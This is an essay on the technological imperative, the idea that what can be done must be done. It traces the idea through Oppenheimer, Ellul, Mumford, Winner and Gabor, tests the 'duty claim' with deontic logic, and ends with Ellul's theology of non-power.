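# The technological imperative in theology: the belief that whatever can be done must be done, and the case for restraint

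## Where the idea comes from

The technological imperative is the belief that being able to build something settles, or nearly settles, whether people will, may or must build it. Historians, philosophers and theologians described the belief in the twentieth century, most of them to attack it. Many of the theologians held that people sometimes have good reason not to do what they can, and that a society unable to see such reasons has misplaced its trust. Other religious thinkers replied that making new things is part of what God asks of human beings.

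The atomic bomb is the usual example. According to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay Protestant theologian, the politician Jacques Soustelle said of the bomb in May 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." France had exploded its first one in the Sahara three months earlier, and Soustelle had until recently been the minister in charge of atomic energy. Ellul treated the remark as a motto for the whole of modern technical development. Soustelle may have meant that France needed the bomb for its defence and could at last have it, but Ellul took him to be making the stronger claim that the possibility created the need.

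J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave a fuller statement of the idea in April 1954, when he testified before a board deciding whether he should keep his security clearance. In the transcript, which Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the board that when people come across something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, and that he could recall nobody who opposed making it, only some debate afterwards about its use.

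Oppenheimer was explaining his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, though writers usually quote the line as a comment on the atomic bomb. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The committee recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, even though its members gave such an effort a better than even chance of success. Oppenheimer told the board that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer signed a milder statement, whose signers hoped that the United States could set an example of limits on total war by holding back.

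President Truman ordered the work to continue anyway, and by 1951 the physicists had a much better design, for which Oppenheimer gave most of the credit to Edward Teller. Oppenheimer testified that he found it hard to imagine the committee's 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by 1951. He said the committee never mentioned the moral and political questions again in its later reports on the hydrogen bomb. The "technically sweet" remark therefore describes how a moral objection faded as the engineering improved, even though people who understood the weapon had put that objection in writing.

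Oppenheimer's testimony needs care as evidence. He offered the remark as his own judgment and warned that some colleagues would disagree. He was also answering the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to play down how firm the 1949 objection had been. Feasibility was never the only pressure. Fear of a German bomb had done much to start the project, and he recalled that work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered. But the war with Japan was still on, and the scientists wanted the weapon ready before it ended.

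Neither Soustelle nor Oppenheimer spoke of a "technological imperative". The idea is a good deal older than the phrase.

### Bacon's research house

Many accounts begin with *New Atlantis*, an unfinished tale by the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon, published soon after his death in 1626. Sailors lost in the Pacific find Bensalem, a Christian island whose most honoured institution is a research college called Salomon's House. One of its Fathers tells the narrator that the college exists to find out the causes of things and to enlarge human power "to the effecting of all things possible". Bacon tied this ambition to religion. The college is also called the College of the Six Days' Works, after the days of creation in Genesis, and its members sing daily hymns of thanks to God and pray for help in putting their discoveries to good use.

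Bacon only partly supports the imperative, though. The purpose of the Fathers' research is to effect all things possible, but the same Fathers meet to decide which of their inventions to publish and which to hold back. They swear an oath to conceal the ones they think should stay secret, and some they do not reveal even to the state.

The historian David Noble placed Bacon in a much longer religious tradition. *Theology and Technology*, Herzfeld's encyclopaedia survey of the field, summarises his account. It starts with medieval monks, whose Rule required the abbey's cellarer to treat every utensil like a sacred vessel of the altar, and with the ninth-century thinker Erigena, who counted the mechanical arts among the gifts God gave people when he made them in his image. It continues through Columbus, Bacon and Newton to astronauts and to transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of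 the human body with technology. Noble saw in all of them a longing to transcend the human condition. If he was right, that longing explains why people have pursued technology with such fervour, but it doesn't show that anyone thought feasibility was a sufficient reason to act.

### Ellul and the word "technique"

The modern discussion starts with Ellul. He wrote his main study around 1950 and published it in Paris in 1954 as *La technique*. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964. Soustelle's remark dates from 1960, so it cannot have been in the original edition. Many critics have complained that the book is fatalistic. Matlack (2015) thinks it is still worth reading, but grants that the argument is gloomy at times and attributes some of the gloom to the period when Ellul wrote it, when the memory of world war was fresh and the atomic age had just begun.

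By "technique" Ellul meant all the methods that people choose for their efficiency, in any field. In *Perspectives on Our Age* he complained that the English word "technology" mainly made people think of engineers' work, whereas he meant "efficient methods applicable in all areas", such as money, economics and athletics. A sprinter's training plan is technique in this sense, and so is an office filing system or a well-run propaganda campaign. If the imperative applies to technique, it affects how people run a hospital or a school as much as whether they build a bomb. Ellul also held that technique had acquired the status of a god, a theological charge that most of his secular readers passed over.

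English had no comparable word until the meaning of "technology" broadened. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traced the change through Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition defined technology as "industrial science"; by 1961 the definition covered all the means by which a people supplies itself with the objects of material culture. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, he noted, most people spoke of machines, tools, factories and crafts, and did not treat technology as a single phenomenon. They would have found it hard to say that technology as such commands anything.

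### The phrase itself

In the 1960s several writers expressed the idea as a short formula. Later writers credit Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-born physicist who invented holography, with a "law" that whatever can be made will be made, though they word it differently. *The triumph of technology* (1967), a System Development Corporation paper by Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner and systems theorist in California, has the subtitle "'can' implies 'ought'", reversing the philosophers' old rule that "ought" implies "can". In the same year the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote of the "imperatives of technology" in *The New Industrial State*, a book about large corporations and their need to plan.

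Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines, used the exact phrase in 1970, in the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. He wrote that Western society had accepted a technological imperative that was as arbitrary as any primitive taboo. He thought it obliged people both to keep inventing and to give in to the inventions "just because they are offered" (quoted in William Manson's *Prophet of Techno-Servitude*, Dissident Voice), whatever they did to human beings. The second duty was Mumford's distinctive contribution, because it extended the idea from the scientists in the bomb stories, who cannot resist making a thing, to the public that cannot refuse it.

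Mumford thought people obeyed the technological imperative as they keep a taboo, without asking for its reasons, although a taboo forbids action and the imperative commands it. Religious comparisons run through *The Myth of the Machine* (Mumford, 1970). In describing the making of the atomic bomb, Mumford cast the wartime president as a king and the secret circle of scientists as his priesthood, on the model of the ancient states that had organised human labour on a vast scale.

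Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, argues that Mumford was not a determinist, though he is easily read as one. Determinists believe that technology develops by its own laws and that society has to follow. In Swer's account, Mumford was much influenced by Freud. He saw modern machinery as the outward expression of a disordered inner life, and believed that people who recovered their balance could build differently. If so, the imperative is a belief that people hold and could give up. This seems the better reading, since Mumford's comparison of the imperative to a taboo would make little sense if he thought it was a law of nature.

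Seven years later Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave the title "The Technological Imperative" to a section of *Autonomous Technology*. He meant something narrower by it: what a technology requires of its surroundings before it will work. The phrase therefore had at least two senses by 1977, and much later confusion comes from switching between them. Winner described something close to Mumford's taboo a page earlier, under a different heading. He wrote that any suggestion of limiting the flow of innovation through rational or humane planning violates "a fundamental taboo".

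### Why theologians took it up

Winner's evidence for the taboo came from people who were trying to be critical. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, had published a report on how to assess the effects of new technologies. The report said repeatedly that it was not meant to "curb or restrain" technology. Winner called such assurances a "ritual oath" that even mild critics had to swear before going any further. If he was right, people profess the belief like an article of faith, before the discussion starts and without having to argue for it.

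Secular writers were already using religious language. Winner reports that the social critic Paul Goodman likened the unrest over science in those years to the Protestant Reformation, and that Mumford thought mankind needed "something like a spontaneous religious conversion". Winner was not persuaded. He thought such comparisons captured the outrage, but that the writers he had studied were mostly baffled because they no longer understood what technology was or how people related to it. His caution matters because every society leaves many of its assumptions unargued, and most of them have nothing to do with religion.

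The technological imperative becomes a serious matter for theologians when it involves trust and obedience, because idolatry, in Jewish and Christian teaching, means giving something made, whether or not it is a statue, the worship, trust or obedience that belong to God alone. The media critic Neil Postman, whom Herzfeld quotes, described a culture that "takes its orders from technology" and also looks to it for authority and satisfaction. He called this the deification of technology. Postman was not writing as a theologian, but his description closely fits the definition of idolatry. Someone who treats "we can" as the end of an argument gives a human product authority over a question that, for a believer, is subject to God's authority.

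The belief also bears on the doctrine of creation. In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in his image and gives them dominion over the earth, and readers have drawn opposite lessons from the passage. The historian Lynn White blamed it for the West's unlimited mastery over nature. The biblical scholar Gerhard von Rad called the human being "only God's representative", like the image of himself that a king sets up in a distant province as a sign of his rule. On von Rad's reading, people have real power to shape the world, but they hold it on behalf of God, to whom the world belongs, so they may not do whatever they can.

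The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that reshaped modern Catholicism, taught in 1965 that created things have their own proper laws and order, which people must respect. Three years later, Pope Paul VI set a much more specific limit by rejecting artificial contraception in *Humanae vitae*, an encyclical (a teaching letter that is among the most authoritative documents a pope issues). Later popes wrote encyclicals about technology in general. Protestants have mostly declined to follow Paul VI on contraception. People who reject the technological imperative can therefore still disagree sharply about which feasible things to refuse.

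### Who holds the belief?

Nearly everyone who named the imperative was criticising it. Ellul, Ozbekhan and Mumford were describing what they took other people to believe, and critics do not always describe a belief as its holders would. Statements from the other side are scarce. Soustelle's is a single sentence, reported at second hand, and Oppenheimer admitted to a habit but did not defend it as a principle. Winner quotes an advocate of faster technological change for whom "a restricted technology is a contradiction in terms", which is about as close to a creed as anything in this early literature.

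The Academy's report is a harder case. It said that technology's benefits "vastly outweigh" its injuries, not that people should develop technology because they can. Evidence could in principle overturn that claim. A person who wants a new vaccine because it will save lives is not obeying a technological imperative, however impatient that person may be with critics. The better test is whether the person hesitates when the expected benefit shrinks or the harm grows, as someone weighing benefits would, or goes ahead and looks for another reason.

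## Four claims that share the name

When people say that a new technology "has to come", they may be predicting it, recommending it, excusing it, or saying that an earlier decision has left them no choice. Writers on the technological imperative have meant all four, sometimes within a few pages.

Human cloning makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a fertility clinic can clone people reliably. Its doctors take the nucleus from one of a patient's cells, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, and implant the embryo in a womb. The child is almost a genetic copy of the patient. Applied to this clinic, the four claims come out as follows:

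- The inevitability claim: if people are able to do a thing, someone will do it. Some clinic will clone a child, whatever the law is.
- The duty claim: if people are able to do a thing, they ought to do it. Clinics ought to clone children, and if they all decline, they have failed at something.
- The permission claim: if people are able to do a thing, they may do it. A clinic that wants to clone children does nothing wrong, and a clinic that would rather not is just as free.
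- The requirement claim: people who adopt a technology have to supply whatever it needs in order to work. A society that has made cloning an ordinary way to have children will need donated eggs, women willing to carry the embryos, and laws about who the parents are.

### Gabor's law

The inevitability claim is usually attributed to Gabor. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, states Gabor's law as "Whatever can be technically realized will be realized." Rognon, a French Reformed pastor and philosopher, reads it as a doctrine of fate. If the law held, no financial, ethical or spiritual consideration would stop a feasible technology. He thinks Christians should deny that it is a law.

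Gabor was probably not a fatalist. A short biography, *Dennis Gabor*, describes him as "suspicious of assumptions of inevitable technological progress". In 1963 he wrote that the future "cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented", which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets anyone predict the future from a list of what is feasible. In *Innovations* (1970), as quoted in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, he wrote that the most urgent problem of today's technology was to repair the damage done by yesterday's. If the law is his, he probably meant it as a complaint about the engineers and governments of his time.

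In *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* (roughly, "The Challenge to Ethics from Technological Power"), the German philosopher Hans Lenk (1981) objected to any such law on the grounds that, on average, only about 5 per cent of patented inventions go into production. People never make most of what they know how to make, presumably because nobody wants it enough to pay for it.

A believer in the law can answer that the other 95 per cent will come later. The usual wording allows this answer because it sets no date, but a law that no delay could count against predicts nothing. A testable version would name a period and a kind of technology, for example that some great power will build any decisive weapon within twenty years of its becoming feasible. Whether history supports such predictions is a separate question. Even if one were true, we would not know from it what the device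 would do. *You can't predict the future by inventing it* makes this point against Gabor's own line from 1963, arguing that the most successful inventions change the world in ways that nobody could foresee when they appeared.

### Ozbekhan's argument

Ozbekhan's "'can' implies 'ought'" is the duty claim, which he offered as a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. As a remedy, he proposed in his System Development Corporation paper that planners first establish norms, meaning the ends a society wants to pursue, and only then assess what is feasible in light of them. He expected this order to free policy from its "traditional prison of 'expediency'" and let people judge proposals by their relevance.

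A society that thinks of technology as triumphant starts instead with what it can do. Since nobody has settled what these abilities are for, being able to do something becomes the reason for doing it. Ozbekhan's planner would first ask what a society wants for its children and for people who cannot have any, then compare cloning with adoption and other treatments. In the order Ozbekhan criticized, the clinic announces that it can clone, and the discussion begins with which patients should come first.

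Lenk described the mechanism a little differently. He held that whatever engineers could make came to fascinate people so much that it acquired a "quasi-normative" force and almost automatically produced the demand that somebody carry it out. His examples range from the moon landings to the atomic bombs dropped on cities. If people follow feasibility because they have not chosen their ends, they can correct this by choosing them, but people who are fascinated may still give way even when their ends are clear. The case of Oppenheimer's committee, whose written objection faded as the design improved, fits Lenk's explanation better.

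At least one prominent scientist, the hydrogen bomb physicist Edward Teller, asserted the duty claim himself. He told the magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft* in 1975 that scientists should apply what they have understood without setting themselves any limits. Lenk, who quotes the interview, called this an inflated ideology of feasibility.

### Permission

The permission claim is weaker than the duty claim, since it leaves everyone free to decline. Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, singled it out for attack. Read literally, it is also absurd. Everyone who has committed a crime was able to commit it, so if ability were enough for permission, nobody would ever have done wrong.

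Anyone who wants to defend the claim therefore has to add a condition. The philosopher A. G. M. van Melsen, who taught at a Catholic university, did so in 1967. Lenk reports that van Melsen considered every intervention in the order of nature ethically permitted if it serves the unfolding of humanity. Lenk wondered whether that would include eugenic breeding, and complained that "the unfolding of humanity" was an empty formula. The condition is vague, but it changes the argument. Under van Melsen's rule, the clinic would have to show not just that its method worked but that cloning was good for people, which its critics could dispute.

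### Winner and the means to the means

Winner used "technological imperative" to mean that a technology works only if its surroundings change to suit it, and he saw nothing occult in this. A technology needs other technologies, trained organisations and resources, some of which nobody had thought of as resources before. He observed that hearts became scarce only when surgeons learned to transplant them. Anyone who has chosen a means to some end must also provide "the means to the means", or the device will do nothing or do the wrong thing.

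The chain can be long. Winner mentions the factories, repair shops, fuel supplies and highways that had to exist before the car could be part of ordinary life. He also quotes the economic historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, when textile machines created a demand for coal and iron, moving them required railways, and the railways required more iron. Sometimes the adjustment comes before the machine, as when countries that wanted to industrialise studied those that already had and rearranged their institutions to match. A government hoping to attract cloning clinics might legalise the sale of human eggs before any clinic had opened.

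None of this makes the original choice necessary. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, because the demands are real but follow from a decision. Even after that decision, a society that has adopted cloning must either supply the eggs or give up cloning. People tend to forget that they can give a technology up. Winner's explanation was that once a technology supports the necessities of life, as electricity does, its requirements become "a moral standard". People then feel that they must build as many power stations as demand requires, and they put any doubt down to malice, stupidity or madness.

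He added that people do not always know the requirements beforehand, so even those who choose carefully may not know what they are committing themselves to. Voters who would accept cloning might well have refused a market in human eggs if someone had told them that cloning would lead to one. This claim has the most truth of the four, and it gives people a reason to examine a technology more closely before they adopt it.

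### Why one claim does not prove another

The technological imperative is persuasive largely because people shift between these claims, usually from a prediction to a recommendation or an excuse. Each shift requires an extra premise, which is usually harder to believe once stated.

"It will happen" does not imply "it should happen". Police can estimate how many burglaries there will be next year, but nobody concludes that those burglaries should happen. Getting from the prediction to the duty requires something like the belief that whatever history brings is an improvement. Winner found such a belief among the promoters of industry, who could not foresee what their innovations would do and so supported their calculations of benefit with "embarrassingly foggy notions of 'progress'". He thought that progress in this sense was a name for drifting.

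"It will happen" does not by itself imply "I may do it", though this step is more tempting. If someone leaves a wallet on a busy train, somebody else is bound to take it, but the first passenger to notice it is not entitled to keep it. Two premises might justify the step. One is that this particular passenger cannot help taking the wallet. Gabor's law does not provide that premise, since it predicts only that somebody will do the thing, not who. The other is that people do no wrong when they bring about what others would have brought about anyway. That premise has serious defenders, and the argument from competition ("if we do not, someone else will") depends on it.

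A saying of Jesus in Matthew's Gospel rejects the inference almost explicitly. Offences must come, he tells his disciples, "but woe to that man by whom the offence cometh". He accepts that offences are inevitable but still holds the person who commits them responsible. Lenk warned that people taking part in technical progress can stop recognising that responsibility when the process seems unstoppable, as it does when writers compare it to an avalanche or to a driverless train that keeps gaining speed.

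There is also a respectable argument from ability to duty. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) Lenk discusses at length, held that power over something makes a person responsible for it, as parents are responsible for a child who depends on them. In that sense Jonas too reversed Kant's rule, deriving duties from what people are able to do. But he meant a trustee's duty to look after whatever is in their power, which a trustee can often fulfil by leaving things alone. On this view, a doctor able to clone children would have a new responsibility towards them, beginning with whether to make them at all.

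Van Melsen drew a more active conclusion from the same growth in power. He argued that because people now have to look after much that they once had to leave to nature, they have a duty to use science for human good, which gives science an unexpectedly charitable role. The duties he and Jonas describe both depend on a premise about what the power is for, so neither follows from having the power alone.

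### Testing the duty claim

Taken literally, the duty claim contradicts itself, given two or three principles that most people accept. The argument that follows is not Ozbekhan's or Lenk's. It needs only a little notation from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. Let ◇p mean that someone can do p, and let Op mean that he or she ought to do p. The duty claim is then:

◇p → Op, for every p.

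The first difficulty is that the clinic can clone a child and can also refrain, so both ◇p and ◇¬p are true. The duty claim then implies both Op and O¬p, so the clinic ought to clone the child and ought not to. This violates the principle that duties do not conflict. Someone could keep both the claim and the principle only by holding that nobody can refrain from anything they are able to do. Duties would then have no use, because people would do everything they could anyway.

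A defender will say that this is a trick, because when Teller told scientists to apply what they understood, he was obviously not counting inaction among their discoveries. So the claim should cover only positive projects, such as building a device or carrying out a procedure.

The restriction does not help for long. Suppose that a laboratory has 10 units of capacity (staff, money and equipment together) and could take on either of two projects, A and B, each of which needs 6. It can do A and it can do B, but the two together would need 12 units, so it cannot do both. The argument then runs:

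1. ◇A and ◇B, because 6 is less than 10.
2. ¬◇(A ∧ B), because 12 is more than 10.
3. OA and OB, from line 1 and the duty claim.
4. O(A ∧ B), from line 3, because two duties make a joint duty.
5. ◇(A ∧ B), from line 4, because "ought" implies "can".

Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. Since nobody disputes the arithmetic, one of the principles or the duty claim itself has to go.

The principle behind line 5 is Kant's. Kleist, in *The Freedom to Design Nature*, distinguishes a weak sense of it, in which no one is obliged to do the impossible, from a very strong one, in which discovering a duty is enough to show that it can be fulfilled. The laboratory example requires only the weak sense, since the laboratory cannot do both projects and so has no duty to do both. The principle that duties do not conflict follows from the principles behind lines 4 and 5, because a person who ought to do p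 and ought not to do p would have a duty both to do p and not to do it, which is impossible.

Line 4 is the weakest step in the argument. Some philosophers think that a person can have two duties and no duty to do both, as when someone has carelessly promised to be in two places at once. A defender of the duty claim who accepts this avoids the contradiction, but must then say that the laboratory does wrong whichever project it chooses. So does every other laboratory, since they all have more ideas than money. The duty claim also doesn't help the laboratory choose between projects.

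Other repairs have similar problems. The duty might belong to society as a whole, so that another laboratory takes on B, but societies have limited budgets too. It might be a duty to do everything eventually, which would work for projects that can wait but not for two projects that would each use up the same valley. Or the duty might be to carry out the best set of projects that the available capacity allows. This version is consistent, and many people would accept it, but someone then has to say what makes one set better than another, which is the choice of ends that Ozbekhan said people were skipping.

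More money would not remove the difficulty altogether. *Ethics on Edge?* (Van Ackeren and Kühler, 2015) discusses "ought implies can" together with another reason a moral claim may lose its force, which is that it is too demanding. A duty to carry out every feasible project would require all of everyone's time, even if no two projects ever competed.

### What the defender can say

The obvious reply is that hardly anyone believes in a universal duty to do whatever is possible. Teller may have come close, but he was speaking to a magazine, and he presumably did not want scientists to build every poison they understood. According to Lenk, Ozbekhan meant his slogan as a description of how technical development actually goes. If so, pointing out a contradiction does not refute it, because institutions do act on demands that cannot all be met, as when a research director has 10 units of capacity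 and 12 units of promising work.

This is a fair reply, but a description has to be accurate. Lenk thought this one was false and again cited the patents. They refute the idea that institutions do everything they can, but they are weaker evidence about what Ozbekhan was describing. An institution may treat feasibility as a strong reason to act and still leave most feasible things undone for lack of money. Lenk's examples on the other side, the moon landings and the bomb, are not much better, because rivalry and war were powerful motives for them. Showing that feasibility itself drives institutions to act would require cases in which work continued after the other reasons for it no longer applied.

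The description is more believable if it claims only that, once engineers have shown that something is possible, the institution expects objectors to explain themselves but does not expect the same of people who want to go ahead. Winner's evidence that American critics of technology felt obliged to insist they were not calling for restraint supports this weaker claim. So does the philosopher Hallvard Hodne Sandve's argument, in a 2023 seminar paper, that talk of feasibility misrepresents substantive moral issues as technical ones. He was mainly concerned with its use in deciding which moral obligations people have, but the same thing happens when "it works" ends a discussion about whether anyone should do it.

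### The default claim

The moral counterpart of that modest description is the default claim that feasibility counts in favour of doing a thing and that anyone who refuses must justify the refusal. The logical test does not rule this claim out, because a laboratory can have a reason to do A and a reason to do B without having a duty to do both, and it can choose between them without contradiction.

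The default claim still needs support, because feasibility alone looks like a poor reason to act. Refraining is feasible too, so if feasibility alone counted in favour of an action, it would count equally in favour of inaction and the two would cancel out. A supporter has to explain why the presumption should favour making something over leaving it unmade.

The best explanation is probably that inventions do more good than anyone can foresee. Winner, who was critical of the default claim, explained the reasoning behind it clearly. Pascal, Leibniz and Babbage did not know what people would later do with calculating machines. If they had needed to prove the value of their machines in advance, they could have named only a small part of it. Winner thought that Western societies learned this lesson two centuries ago and made a habit of letting technology develop without demanding to know the results,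 because it is most productive when nobody foresees or controls them.

He answered that many of the bad results were foreseeable. Anyone could have predicted that cities would grow louder, and acted before the noise endangered health. Instead, people treated the harms as an unavoidable part of progress. He noted that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began studying its effects on them. Also, if nobody can foresee an invention's benefits, nobody can foresee all of its harms either, and some harms are permanent.

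Some critics would put the burden of justification on the builders when a technology threatens permanent harm. Lenk discusses the philosopher Robert Spaemann, who argued in 1980 that the state must stop nuclear power stations from going into operation. Spaemann thought that present benefits could not justify consequences that later generations would be unable to undo. He also pointed to a dam in Tennessee that a court had kept out of service because filling it would have wiped out a species of small fish. The law put the burden on the builders even though they had finished most of the work, but Congress soon exempted the dam.

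Lenk thought Spaemann was too strict. He said that by Spaemann's standard nobody should ever have started driving cars, and that leaving later generations without enough energy might also be wrong. He wanted people to keep weighing benefits against harms, provided that they counted the interests of those not yet born and, in doubtful cases, sided with the people most affected. Under Lenk's rule, the builders' burden of proof grows as the possible harm becomes larger, longer-lasting or more likely to fall on people who never agreed to it.

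Whether a refusal needs justifying also depends on who is refusing, and on whose behalf. A government that forbids cloning interferes with the clinic and its patients, who can reasonably ask for reasons. A clinic that could clone children but prefers to treat infertility in other ways interferes with nobody. It may owe an explanation to patients whom it alone could help, but otherwise it need not justify its choice, just as a novelist need not account for the books she decided not to write. The default claim is therefore much more plausible as a rule against banning things without good reason than as a rule that people must explain every capability they leave unused.

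## Jacques Ellul: technology as a false god, and the choice of non-power

The duty claim contradicts itself and hardly anyone defends it outright, yet people often act as though it were true. Ellul thought this was because people in industrial societies had made technique sacred. People don't give up something sacred because a critic has found a contradiction in it, so besides arguing, he recommended the practice of leaving some of one's power unused.

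Ellul worked this out in two sets of books. He never mentions his faith in the sociological ones, including *The Technological Society*, and responds to them in the theological ones. He had meant to publish the two together. *Technological Morality vs. The Ethics of Freedom* (Marques-Rollison, 2024) quotes a late letter in which he recalled a manuscript of more than a thousand pages that alternated chapters on technique with chapters of theology. No publisher wanted such a book from an unknown author. The sociological chapters came out alone in 1954, and the theological ones became *The Ethics of Freedom*, so many readers encountered his critique of technology without his theological response.

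### How technique grows

City traffic illustrates Ellul's account. Cheap cars crowd the streets, so the city puts up traffic lights. Lights on separate timers cause new jams, so engineers connect them to a control room, which then needs sensors and computers. Each step deals with a problem the last one caused and makes a further step possible, and nobody ever decides that computers should regulate how people cross the city. Ellul called this self-augmentation. In *The Technological Society* he claimed that it is irreversible within a civilisation and follows a geometric progression, because a new method usually has uses in several fields. If every method led to two more, a single invention would lead to 1,024 new methods at the tenth step.

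Ellul thought the choices people make as technique develops hardly count as choices. Once engineers have measured two methods and found that one gets more done at a lower cost, the decision is settled, and anyone who prefers the other looks sentimental. Rognon explains that technique, in Ellul's account, has causes but no purpose.

Technique also develops without regard to anyone's values. In a 1983 essay excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), Ellul wrote that science and technique develop towards immediate objectives, such as solving a particular problem. He said they rarely serve a wider goal and never serve an ideal such as justice, and that theologians and philosophers cannot get a line of research dropped for the sake of a value.

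In Ellul's view, efficiency then becomes a morality of its own. In Marques-Rollison's summary, being normal replaces being good, behaviour matters rather than motives, and a thing is good because it succeeds. Ellul concluded that when efficiency has displaced every other value, people fall back on the one rule left, that "everything that can be done, ought to be done". Song (2024) quotes this statement of the duty claim from one of Ellul's later essays in *Ellul's Ethics of Non-Power in a Digital World of Technique and Productivity*.

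Winner's work on what technologies need before they will function supports the first half of this account, but the claim about values goes too far. Ethics boards regularly reject experiments on people that scientists could carry out, and the court kept the Tennessee dam out of service to protect a fish. Ellul could reply that such refusals are small and seldom last, as Congress's exemption for the dam suggests, but then he would have to replace "never" with "not often". Lenk's figures on unused patents are weaker evidence against Ellul than against Gabor, because people who choose by efficiency will leave most inventions unused.

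### Profaning Gabor's law

Self-augmentation was only part of Ellul's explanation for why people give way to technique. In *The New Demons*, which Rognon quotes, he blamed their subjection on the sacredness they had given to technique, not on technique itself. People treat something as sacred in this sense when it both fascinates and frightens them, when they make sacrifices to it, and when they take offence at criticism of it. Yet technique had done more than anything else to strip the sacred from the world. Ellul argued that people always have to believe in something, so they transferred their reverence to the thing that had destroyed its earlier objects.

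Nordenhaug (2024), in *Technological Agency and Dialectical Freedom*, compares technique to the idols of the Old Testament. An idol is a piece of stone to an outsider, but it has power over its worshippers because they trust it and arrange their lives around it. He adds that technique's worshippers call their idol "we" rather than "technique", as when people say that "we" will solve hunger or climate change and mean that technical systems will. If the comparison holds, some of the necessity that people feel is real, since a city full of cars does need traffic lights, and they create the rest themselves.

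Ellul also had theological grounds for expecting this. Gill, in *Jacques Ellul*, traces them to Ellul's view of the fall, the break between human beings and God in Genesis. Ellul believed that after the fall, the will to power replaced love and the world became a place of necessity. He took the New Testament's "principalities and powers" to be forces that can turn an ordinary reality, such as money or the state, into something people cannot resist or control, and he counted technology among them.

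Rognon treats Gabor's law as the creed of this religion and calls Christian ethics a "profanation" of it. To profane something originally meant to take it out of the temple and put it to ordinary use. A Christian who profanes Gabor's law can keep her telephone and have a hospital scan, but she stops regarding the next device as inevitable and asks whether it is useful and whether she wants it. Ellul thought she must also give up her fear of technique, because a person who is terrified of it still credits it with the power of a god.

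It is hard to tell, though, whether people revere a technology or merely have good reason to rely on it. Ellul's examples of misplaced faith included the confidence that medicine would soon defeat cancer. Doctors have since learned to cure most children with leukaemia, so the confidence had some basis. Sacrifice is probably a better sign of worship than hope is. People who give up sleep or friendships for a technology, and take offence when asked whether it was worth it, fit Ellul's description much more closely than cancer patients who hope for a cure.

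### Power, powerlessness and non-power

Ellul's remedy concerns power because he thought technique consists of power. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) criticised the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta for hoping that modern technology would enrich human life if governments let it develop freely. Ellul complained that Richta had never asked how instruments of domination could lead people to give and love.

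He coined the term "non-power" on the model of "non-violence". His longest discussion of it is in *Theology and Technique* (2024) by Ellul, Gill and colleagues, an unfinished book from the 1970s that his family and several scholars assembled after his death. Rognon sets out the definitions:

- Power is being able to do something.
- Powerlessness is being unable to do it.
- Non-power is being able to do it and choosing not to.

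In the notation used earlier for the duty claim, power is ◇p, powerlessness is ¬◇p, and non-power is ◇p and ¬p, provided the person chose ¬p. Non-power therefore requires power, so a country with no physicists and no uranium is not practising non-power when it has no bomb.

Rognon also describes non-power as refusing to do everything that we can do. This means that people choose, from what is possible, what serves life and love, not that they refuse to act at all.

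Ellul found the pattern in the Gospels. Jesus asks John the Baptist to baptise him, although he outranks John and John protests that it should be the other way round. In the wilderness, the devil invites Jesus to turn stones into bread, to rule the kingdoms of the world, and to throw himself off the temple so that angels will catch him. Gill reports that Ellul took the bread to represent every natural need, the kingdoms every kind of domination, and the leap the wish to prove one's own divinity. Jesus refuses, even though he is hungry. He later feeds a crowd by a miracle and heals the sick, so he does not object to miracles as such. According to Rognon, he declines the ones that would only display his power.

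When soldiers come to arrest him, Jesus says that he could call on more than twelve legions of angels, but he does not. This is the clearest case of non-power, because he mentions the power he is declining to use, and his own life is at stake. While he is on the cross, people tell him to come down, and priests jeer that he saved others but cannot save himself. If Ellul is right, they are mistaken to think him powerless, and non-power can look exactly like weakness to everyone watching.

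Ellul saw all these scenes as applications of "Love your enemies", but they support his case less than he wanted. In them Jesus gives up his own safety, comfort or standing, but he never leaves a sick person unhealed. In Matthew's Gospel, moreover, he refuses to summon the angels because the scriptures have to be fulfilled. That makes his refusal part of a plan, whereas Ellul described non-power as love and service "for nothing".

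### Why Ellul would not call it effective

Non-violence is one part of non-power. A man who could hit back and does not is practising both, but non-power also includes choices that do not involve violence. Rognon's everyday examples include driving more slowly than the car allows, staying out of the competition for advancement at work, and teaching children to cooperate instead of competing.

Non-power also differs from non-violence in its aim. Non-violence usually comes with a social theory and an objective, and its defenders point to Gandhi to show that it can win. Ellul distrusted this defence because people who choose non-violence for its effectiveness will choose violence when violence works better. He thought this was how violent wings came to take over non-violent movements. He wanted people to be able to say of their conduct, in words that Rognon quotes, "it is not efficient (so what?),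 but it is good, just and true". Song describes a similar slide in Silicon Valley. Silence might have been a way of refusing to produce, but companies there have taken up Buddhist mindfulness to keep their workers creative.

Ellul gave the theological basis in his "Meditation on Inutility", which Ellul Forum (2023) reprinted. It is based on a saying of Jesus in Luke's Gospel that servants who have done all that their master commanded should call themselves unworthy, which Ellul read as "useless". God told Adam to till a garden in which everything already grew, and he asks people to pray although he knows what they need. Ellul thought people should do these things anyway and call them useless only afterwards: "The judgment of uselessness is no excuse for inaction." He thought people are free in doing such things because God could achieve the same ends without them, whereas someone who acts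 only for results has to do what circumstances require.

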